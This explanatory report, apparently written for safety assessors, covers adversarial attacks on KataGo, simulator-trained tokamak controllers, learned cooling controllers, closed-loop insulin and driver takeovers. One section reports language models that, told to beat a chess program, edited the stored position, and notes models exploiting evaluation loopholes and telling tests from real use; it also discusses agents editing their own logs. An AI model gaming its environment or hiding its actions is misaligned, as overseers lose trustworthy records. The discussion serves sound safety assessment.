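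In Go, the reward is simple because the program learns from winning, which is also the aim. The best programs also play far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether an opponent could still exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It first trained against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

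The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without look-ahead search. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against this defended version. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

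The ring attack also worked on KataGo without the passing rule. The table gives the results by the number of "visits", or steps of look-ahead search, that KataGo made before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence.

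The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. But a Go expert on the research team learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo in July 2026, the organisers gave Shin two stones and a time advantage. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that people cannot compete with top programs on even terms. Kwon (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* that Shin won two games to one. The expert and Shin played different versions of KataGo.

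Two findings matter for safeguards that rely on a model's past record or its own confidence. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo also typically predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so a fallback that took over when its confidence dropped would have come too late.

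In the event tree, p therefore depends on who supplies the inputs. If one opponent in 10,000 knows the trick, KataGo's average win rate hardly changes, but its chance of losing to that opponent is close to 100 per cent. Fraudsters have a similar motive to search for weaknesses in a fraud detector. A tool that reads X-rays usually has no such opponents, though an unusual patient could reveal a weakness by chance.

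### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge small groups of stones correctly but fail on larger ones.

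| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | Defended well against the original | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage | Lost 81% at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

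The nine rounds made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won almost none when the program searched more deeply. But another attacker, the last one from the nine rounds, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that blocking a known attack is easy, but blocking one that can adapt remains unsolved. The transformer's failure makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause of the weakness, and they suspect self-play training instead.

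*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported a similar result outside games, after testing a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Extra training cut successful attacks on the network's main weak point by 96 per cent, from 36,610 to 1,339, but a newly trained attacker then found another.

### When the environment is not closed

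A Go program that can only name a point on the board has no way to cheat, but an agent that plays by typing commands on a computer may be able to open the files that store the game. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, some language models told to beat a strong chess program changed the stored position instead of outplaying the program. The rules of chess are complete, but they did not cover everything the models could do on the computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish tests from real use.

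Both habits also make the log less useful. An agent that can edit the game's files might also edit the record of what it did, so the log should be stored where the agent cannot change it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a perfect log of the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. If a developer leaves an internet connection open so that an agent can download software, the agent might also use it to send an email or change a stranger's database. Restarting the sandbox would not undo either action, and both reach people outside it, so a single connection can break both the reset condition and the no-outsiders condition. An assessor should therefore list each connection and what it allows, rather than rely on the word "sandbox".

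Some connections are harmless. Wang and colleagues let the public play against their adversary on a Go server for a month, and the players risked nothing more than losing a game.

### From simulator to fusion machine

Researchers often train a policy in a simulator because they can reset it, and then run the policy on a machine that they cannot reset. One example is the tokamak, a nuclear fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma in a ring. Plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), so a person cannot approve each command.

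Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained controllers in a simulator and then ran them on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. During training, they varied uncertain plasma properties and simulated sensor noise and delays. The tests on TCV showed that transfer was possible, but conventional controllers still had advantages. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, set out to improve accuracy, reduce the error that remains once the plasma settles, and shorten training for new tasks. Their experiments on TCV confirmed the gains from simulation. Other researchers have since used reinforcement learning on the DIII-D tokamak in the United States to control the risk of one kind of instability.

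*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) shows what an assessor might ask for before a policy moves from simulation to a real tokamak. The paper's policy has run only in simulation. Every half second it adjusts the plasma's current, heating and shape to keep the stored energy and the safety factor on target. The safety factor indicates how close the plasma is to instability. Training used up to 4,000 episodes of 200 seconds, or about 220 hours of simulated plasma.

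The reward is the product of two scores, one for stored energy and one for the safety factor. Each score is 1 when the error is zero and falls to 0.1 when the stored energy is off by 200 megajoules or the safety factor is off by 2. A policy that got one quantity exactly right and missed the other by that much would earn 0.1, whereas averaging the two scores would give it 0.55. The reward has no term for wear on the machine, so the designers would have to limit wear in some other way.

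Choi and colleagues froze the policy and tested it in four ways:

- They gave it a range of fixed targets and starting states.
- They moved the target during operation.
- They added a constant error to the stored-energy measurement.
- They changed the simulated physics, including how heat moves through the plasma and how much heating power it absorbs.

They report that the policy responded appropriately to the false measurements and kept robust control when the physics changed. The measurement test checked whether the policy would bring the measured value back towards the target, to show that it was using feedback and had not memorised a setting. A policy that passes will therefore push the real stored energy about 20 megajoules too high if the sensor reads 20 megajoules too low. The steam valve in the earlier example had the same problem. Protection against a faulty sensor has to come from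 a second sensor or a separate limit.

The simulation also leaves out the physical behaviour of the equipment that carries out the commands, and adds no random noise to the plasma measurements. The policy comes from a single training run, so another run might behave differently. Choi and colleagues count a target as met if both errors are within 5 per cent, but they chose that figure for analysis, not as a safety limit. They say only that such a controller could potentially transfer to a real tokamak.

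On a real machine, each action also changes what the controller measures next, so small errors can build up. Operators can start another plasma after a failure, but any damage to the wall remains.

### Game results in a risk file

A result from a game or simulator can add a hazard to a manufacturer's risk file, which records hazards, risk estimates and control measures. The boat shows that a system can score well while failing at its task, and KataGo shows that a very strong system can have a weakness its users have not noticed. The manufacturer then has to explain why its own system does not have the same problem, or how it limits the damage. It can also use the same methods to train an adversary against its own product before somebody else does.

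A game result is much weaker evidence for a probability. If a system has no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the usual calculation puts its failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. KataGo with the passing rule lost none of its 1,000 games against the first adversary, but without search it then lost all 1,048 games against the second. The calculation was valid only for opponents like those in the test, and a failure rate measured in a simulator likewise applies only to the conditions that the simulator reproduces.

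Severity has to be estimated from the real setting, because nobody can get hurt in a closed environment. The correction rate d also has to be estimated there, unless the people who will supervise the system take part in the simulation and face realistic faults and time limits. A simulator can still support a narrower claim, for example that a controller stays within set limits when a named sensor is wrong by up to a stated amount. The manufacturer can write that range of error into the system's operating conditions and provide a fallback for anything outside it, but still needs to test the real machine to show that the simulator was accurate enough.

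## Systems that act in physical control loops

In a control loop, a system measures, acts, and then measures conditions that its own action has changed. One mistake can therefore lead to another, and some physical effects, such as a burst pipe or a delivered dose of insulin, cannot be undone.

### One cycle and five ways to fail

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a learned controller for chiller plants, which make the cold water that air-conditions large buildings. Every five minutes, BCOOLER takes in 50 measurements, such as water temperatures and flow rates. Its neural networks then predict how each of up to 100,000 combinations of settings would affect the plant over the next 15 minutes. It sends one combination to the plant, and the measurements it takes five minutes later reflect the plant's response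 to those settings.

The cycle can fail at five points:

| Stage | Failure | Example in a chiller plant |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A sensor reading is wrong | A thermometer drifts, or keeps repeating the same value |
| Interpret | The state is unlike the training data | Someone cleans a heat exchanger, and the chiller's efficiency jumps |
| Choose | The action is unsafe | The controller turns off a chiller that the building will need within two hours |
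| Act | The action comes too late | Searching through the options takes longer than the minute allowed |
| Repeat | The changed plant leads to the next error | The building warms up, and the controller has little data on a building that warm |

A diagnostic tool can also fail at the first four points, but one error does not produce the next, though several may have a common cause. If the tool reads photographs of moles from 1,000 patients and misses one melanoma, the other 999 photographs stay the same. In the chiller plant, however, a thermometer that reads too cold leads the controller to reduce cooling. The building then warms into a range where the model's predictions are poor, so the next setting may be worse.

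The loop can also correct errors. If the controller makes the water slightly too cold, the next reading shows it and the controller can reduce the cooling. This works only if the sensors register the error and the controller has learned how to correct it.

### How errors accumulate

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad the accumulation can get. They study imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps the copy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

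T²ε

The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. After one wrong action, the copy may be in a situation the expert never encountered, so the training data contain no example of what to do there.

At an error rate of 0.0001, the expected number of mistakes in 1,000 independent cases is 0.1. In a loop that runs for 1,000 steps, about three and a half days at BCOOLER's pace, the upper bound on that number is 1,000² × 0.0001, or 100.

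The bound describes the worst case, but some problems come within a factor of about two of it. For a task in which each output becomes the input to the next prediction, a formula from Ross and colleagues gives an average of about 47 mistakes per run with these numbers. About 90 per cent of runs would contain no mistakes, while the rest would go wrong for roughly half their length.

Corrective data can reduce the growth from quadratic to linear. The method that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger, lets the copy act and records the situations it gets into. The expert then labels each one with the right action, and the copy trains again on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the training data cover the situations that the copy's own mistakes create. If ε is now the error rate in those situations, the extra cost is at most

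uTε

where u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the same error rate and number of steps, the bound is 0.1 if u is 1, and 1 if u is 10. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T.

When even the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again. Corrective data therefore help when a room has become too warm but not when a seal has burst. The bounds also cap the cost of a step at 1, so an assessor who includes a death must put it on the same scale as a slightly warm room. Someone also has to let an imperfect copy run to collect its mistakes, which is easy in the racing game that Ross and colleagues used but may be dangerous in a plant.

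BCOOLER learns from energy use instead of copying an expert, so these bounds do not apply to it directly. But Luo and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They had less than a year of data from the plant's old rule-based controller, which rarely varied many of its settings. Models trained on those data predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the settings at all, so they were useless for choosing between settings. Luo and colleagues discovered this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected. As part of the fix, they trained only on data BCOOLER had generated, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

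### Google's data centres

Google's data-centre cooling went from decision support to direct control within about two years. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first stage, in which neural networks recommended settings and operators checked and applied them. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy in a test at a live data centre.

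The operators then asked whether they could get similar savings without entering the settings by hand, because doing so took too much effort and supervision. Google removed the approval step to save work, and nobody presented the change as a safety improvement. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) list eight safeguards for the new system, which sends its own commands every five minutes:

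- It estimates its uncertainty about each action and discards those with low confidence.
- The AI checks its chosen action against the operators' safety limits, and the data centre's local control system checks it again against its own.
- Software continuously monitors whether the AI is breaking a safety limit.
- If it does, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
- The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment.
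- The AI in the cloud stays in constant communication with the plant.
- Conventional rules can run the cooling whenever the AI is off.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

The double check replaces some of the vetting that operators used to do. The communication link matters more than before, because previously losing it meant only that the operators got no advice. Google also accepted smaller savings by restricting the system to a narrower range of conditions than it might have handled.

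Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over past performance grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. This saving under direct control cannot be compared directly with the 40 per cent achieved with advice, because the two were measured differently. The 40 per cent comes from switching the recommendations on and off at one site, while the 30 per cent is a twelve-month average of energy used per unit of cooling, compared with a historical baseline. Gamble and Gao describe the operation as safe but do not give the number of broken limits, automatic switches or overrides. An assessor would need those figures to estimate the model's error rate or to tell how much of the safety came from the safeguards.

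The later tests of BCOOLER are more informative. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, tested it for three months at each of two sites. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. They left out the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at a university and 13 per cent less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At the one site for which they give figures, BCOOLER kept temperatures and flows within their limits about as often as the rule-based controller did.

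*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these tests as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from reinforcement learning in a working data centre. It also reports criticism that Google's 40 per cent figure was not peer reviewed and could not be reproduced. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may have little relevance to an operator's own sites.

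Direct control has not replaced advice. In October 2026, a data-centre company announced that it would deploy AI agents across its sites to spot faults and guide its staff (Salivio, 2026, *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*). The agents can read the plant's data but cannot change its settings.

### Closed-loop insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. Nobody approves the dose, although most systems rely on the user to enter meals.

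The delay between action and effect makes an insulin pump's control loop hard to manage. Insulin from a pump takes about an hour to reach full effect and keeps working for several hours. A controller that used only the latest glucose reading would keep adding insulin before the earlier doses had worked. The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered, so these systems track how much is still active and limit further doses.

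The protection a limit gives depends on whether it applies to the hourly dose or to the total extra insulin active at one time. In a hypothetical example, one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 3 mmol/L, the pump normally gives one unit an hour, and the algorithm may give up to three. If the sensor wrongly reads high for two hours, the pump can deliver four extra units, enough to lower glucose by 12 mmol/L and seriously endanger someone who started at a healthy 7. If a second limit allowed only one extra unit to be active at a time, glucose would fall by about 3 mmol/L, to the bottom of the normal range. But the second limit would also slow treatment when the high reading was real.

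The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. If the algorithm predicts low glucose, it can suspend insulin. If the sensor stops working, the pump can return to a background rate that the user and their clinician set in advance. Neither fallback is always safe. A person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, within hours. The background rate can also be too much if the algorithm has just given a large dose because of a false reading. An alarm relies on the user to step in, but the user may be asleep.

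Randomised trials support closed-loop insulin delivery. In the *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to a closed-loop system and 56 to an insulin pump and glucose sensor without closed-loop control. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59 per cent in the other. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, and one person in the closed-loop group had ketoacidosis.

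The trial provides much better evidence of benefit than of safety from rare harms. There were no cases of severe low glucose among 112 people, but the true risk over six months could still be as high as 2.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Many current trials probably have the same limitation, since the median trial in Rokach's whole registry sample enrolled 193 people. Even if all 193 used the system and none came to harm, the risk could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

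### Safeguards faster than a person

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) argues that requiring human approval often defeats the purpose of using machine learning, which is to react faster than people can. Manheim proposes that people instead set limits on what the system may do and adjust them at human speed as conditions change. Automatic safeguards would then enforce those limits, whatever reward the system is trying to maximise.

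**Action limits** are the simplest of these safeguards. BCOOLER has 59, including a rule that a chiller's water temperature must be set between 40 and 52 °F. The software discards every option outside the limits before sending a command to the plant, so it blocks extreme actions whether they come from a bad sensor, an unfamiliar state or a flaw in the model. But the limits don't stop a permitted action that is wrong at the time, such as setting the water to 52 °F when the building needs it at 42 °F.

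BCOOLER also has 24 limits on measured quantities, such as the temperature of the water supply. These are weaker because the controller has to predict whether an action will break them. Luo and colleagues found that some limits were so tight that they conflicted with each other and left the controller no permitted action.

How a limit is chosen determines how much protection it gives. Manheim contrasts limits backed by a proof, such as a following distance that lets a driverless car stop in time, with "circuit breakers" such as the maximum price movement allowed on a stock exchange. Circuit breakers don't require the good model of the system's behavior that a proof does. However, a system can do harm without reaching the limit a circuit breaker sets.

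**An independent safety function** is a separate device or program that brings equipment to a safe state when a particular danger arises. On the heated tank from earlier, a mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure, regardless of the model's temperature estimate. It can prevent a burst after a false reading, an unfamiliar state or an unsafe command, because it responds to the pressure, whatever caused it. A safety function doesn't protect against dangers the engineers did not foresee, and it needs its own way of measuring.

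BCOOLER shows why separate measurements matter for safety checks. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the thermometer in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the supply thermometer read 45 °F. This saved energy if the supply thermometer was right. If it had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm, and any safety check using the same thermometer would have missed the problem.

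A learned controller can also make accidents more frequent by increasing how often a plant needs a safety function. Suppose a relief valve fails to open one time in 100. If the plant needs the valve once every ten years, a failure leads to an accident about once in 1,000 years. If a new controller saves money by running the plant closer to its limit, and the plant then needs the valve once a year, an accident happens about once in 100 years, even though the valve is as reliable as before.

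**Detecting unfamiliar inputs** lets a system avoid situations that its training did not cover. BCOOLER uses ten neural networks that start from different random values and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. It adds one standard deviation of their predictions to the average, then compares the result with the limit. If the average predicted water temperature is 44 °F and the limit is 45 °F, an action passes when the standard deviation is 0.5 °F but fails when it is 1.5 °F.

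This catches many unfamiliar states, but it misses a false reading that looks normal. It also fails when all ten networks are confidently wrong, as KataGo was until just before it lost its ring of stones. In 5 per cent of cycles, or about 14 times a day, BCOOLER favours promising actions that it is uncertain about, to learn from them. Those actions must still stay within the limits, but exploring conflicts with avoiding the unfamiliar.

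**A fallback controller** takes over when another safeguard detects a problem. In the BCOOLER tests, control returned automatically to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set amount or produced no valid action. A person had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume. A fallback stops a run of errors from continuing and also handles crashes and late output. It does not help with problems that fail to trigger the handover. It may also depend on the same faulty sensor as the main controller, or take over when the plant is already in a state it cannot handle.

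In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Egawa and Mariani (2022) describe a third option for when engineers know of no safe limits and no safe fallback, which is to have several learned systems vote on the output. They recommend that the systems differ in their training data, development teams and sensors. Voting can catch one system's mistake, but not an error that most of them share.

**Staged release** limits the damage a system can do while no one yet knows how well the other safeguards work. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for controllers of liquid cooling in computers, sets out four stages. Developers run the controller first in a simulator, which has the transfer problems already described, and then on a physical test rig. Next, they run it in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where it calculates actions from live readings but only records them. Finally, they give it supervised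 control of a non-critical part of the plant.

Shadow mode reveals bad readings, slow calculations and plainly unsafe choices at no risk to the plant. But the old controller still runs the plant, so shadow mode doesn't test how the new one responds to the results of its own actions. The new controller's error rate in shadow mode is the ε in the T²ε bound, measured in situations that the old controller's decisions produced. Only the last stage tests whether errors accumulate, and even that may miss rare events. The BCOOLER tests, for example, ran while the weather was changing between warm and cool, so they didn't cover a full summer or winter.

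Retraining can also make the earlier stages out of date. BCOOLER retrained its model every day on all the data it had collected, so the version in control was always newer than the one engineers had first approved.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

Engineers who build safety functions usually follow functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, which applies across industries. Mature standards of this kind do not cover AI, and some forbid it, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. That report distinguishes three uses of AI:

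- AI forms part of a safety function, for example by deciding when to stop a machine.
- AI controls the equipment, and a safety function without AI keeps it safe.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

Google's cooling system and BCOOLER are closest to the second use. A relief valve on a plant with a learned controller is a clear example, because the engineers can rely on the valve without proving that the controller is safe.

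TR 5469 also grades AI by how directly it affects safety. The definitions in the table come from the draft (ISO/IEC, 2023), and the boiler examples are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and can make automated decisions about its function | A neural network decides when to shut down an overheating boiler |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but cannot make such decisions | A neural network checks the shutdown system for wear |
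| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the function cannot make automated decisions | An AI tool helps develop a wear display for technicians |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the boiler needs to shut down |
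| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model on another computer forecasts fuel bills |

The levels do not measure autonomy. A controller that runs a boiler without anyone approving its actions could be at level C, while a network that only checks for wear is at A2. Level C is easy to underestimate because it includes controllers that place more demands on a safety function, like the one that needs the relief valve every year. A second scale in the draft grades how far existing safety standards can cover the AI technology. In its first class, engineers can develop and review the technology using those standards.

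The certification company Nemko explains that TR 5469, as a technical report, offers guidance but imposes no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, keeps the same three uses for the guidance part. BSI also says the series will include specific details on machine learning and general points on how security threats can affect safety.

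ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

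## Systems that act while a person supervises

A supervised system keeps acting when its supervisor looks away, whereas an advisory tool waits for its user. Designers of a fully autonomous system know that nobody will be watching it, so they have to build in a fallback. Designers of a supervised system may leave some dangers to the supervisor, who may assume that the system will handle them. Control also has to pass from the machine to the person, usually when something is already going wrong. The person may take over too late, overreact, or be unsure whether they or the system is in charge.

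### The four steps of a takeover

If a car is steering itself along a motorway and the lane markings end at roadworks, the driver has to complete four steps to prevent a crash.

| Step | What the driver has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that the markings have gone, or hear a warning | The driver is looking at a phone |
| Understand | Work out that the car is drifting towards a barrier | The driver thinks the car is changing lanes |
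| Decide | Choose between steering and braking | The driver waits to see whether the car will correct itself |
| Act | Steer back without hitting the next car | The driver turns the wheel too sharply |

Each step depends on the one before. If a driver completes each of the four steps in time in 90 per cent of the cases that reach it, the correction rate d is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

A takeover continues after the driver first touches the wheel. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), which tests scents and sounds as prompts, points out that a driver can respond quickly and still manoeuvre badly.

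Understanding depends on situation awareness, which *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, published by the UK government, divides into perceiving the surroundings, comprehending what is happening and predicting what will happen next. In one simulator experiment, drivers played a game on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. Those given four seconds' warning looked at 29 per cent of the places where a hazard might emerge, while those given six seconds looked at 47 per cent. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain situation awareness.

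### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervisors find takeovers so hard long before cars could steer themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. The argument has seven premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
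2. People are bad at watching for rare events. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.
3. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.
4. If a computer makes decisions faster than the operator and takes more into account, the operator cannot check them in real time.
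5. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of the process, and both fade without use.
6. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.
7. The operator has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than usual.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone who has been controlling the process all along can do. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. This lack of practice is another reason the correction rate may fall as a model improves.

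The premises are not equally strong. The second comes from vigilance experiments. For the fifth, Bainbridge cites studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, and infers that an experienced operator who only monitors will become more like a novice. Practice can slow that decline, and Bainbridge recommends simulators or a short period of manual control in each shift. The fourth holds only when judging a decision is about as hard as making it, and judging is sometimes easier. For example, a driver can see that the car is heading for a barrier without understanding its neural network.

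Bainbridge also warns that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a car's steering system might correct for a slowly deflating tyre until it can't correct any further. The driver then has to take over a car that suddenly pulls to one side.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter most for supervision:

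| SAE level | What the person does | Who provides the fallback | Type of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watches the road at all times | The driver, with or without a warning | Supervised |
| 3 | May stop watching in specified conditions, but must respond to a takeover request | The driver, after a request | Autonomous until it asks for help |
| 4 | Rides as a passenger | The system | Autonomous within its operating conditions |

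A car's automation level describes how the designers divide responsibility between car and driver, and is a poor guide to how well the car drives. Tesla makes this point about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports a request for European approval. The software can change lanes, turn at junctions and handle roundabouts, but it is Level 2 because the driver must supervise it throughout.

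FSD monitors the driver through a cabin camera and the steering wheel. It issues escalating warnings to an inattentive driver and eventually slows the car to a stop. Tesla reports that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes had a monitoring warning in the seven seconds before them, and concludes that drivers are highly attentive. But this figure includes only inattention that the monitor detected, and the monitor could miss a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else.

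### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In one collection of 520 cases from the literature, the studies' mean times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer.

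The best-known long takeover times come from a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), 26 people drove at 70 miles per hour, with and without a distracting task, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond to non-urgent requests. At that speed a car covers about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who know there is no hurry may choose to respond slowly, so the longest time does not measure how fast they could respond in an emergency.

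Drivers take longer to regain control of a car than to respond. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports that drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, about seven seconds in total. This second stage lasted up to 21.2 seconds.

Some cars give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars in situations their lane-keeping could not handle. The cars alerted the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane, which is too late for any plausible driver to rely on the warning.

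Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when a warning gives drivers more time than they need, but get worse when it comes much too early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm. The researchers propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. The margin would have to cover errors in the prediction, and these errors matter most for the slowest drivers.

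At Level 2 the system may give no warning, and the driver has to spot the problem. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers. Their main analysis covers the 6,206 that happened while the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged.

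The danger often kept growing after the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5 per cent of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing in at disengagement, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five.

The physics explains part of the delay. If s is the gap and c the closing speed, time to collision starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

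c² / s

If a car is 30 metres behind another vehicle and closing at a constant 10 metres per second, it will collide in three seconds. The time to collision starts to increase only when the driver brakes harder than about 3.3 metres per second squared, relative to the vehicle ahead. Gentle braking meets the usual definition of a takeover, but it may not prevent the crash.

These data cover only cases in which the system disengaged, so they can't show how often a driver failed to notice that a takeover was necessary. The drivers also may not be typical, because they used cars with special recording software and many volunteered their data.

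### Crash rates in 2026

The best crash data come from driverless cars. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. It compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
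| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The difference is far too large to be chance, though the exact percentage is uncertain because there were so few crashes.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human figures also include drunk and tired drivers and older cars, so the comparison shows that Waymo is safer than current traffic, but not how much safer it is than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

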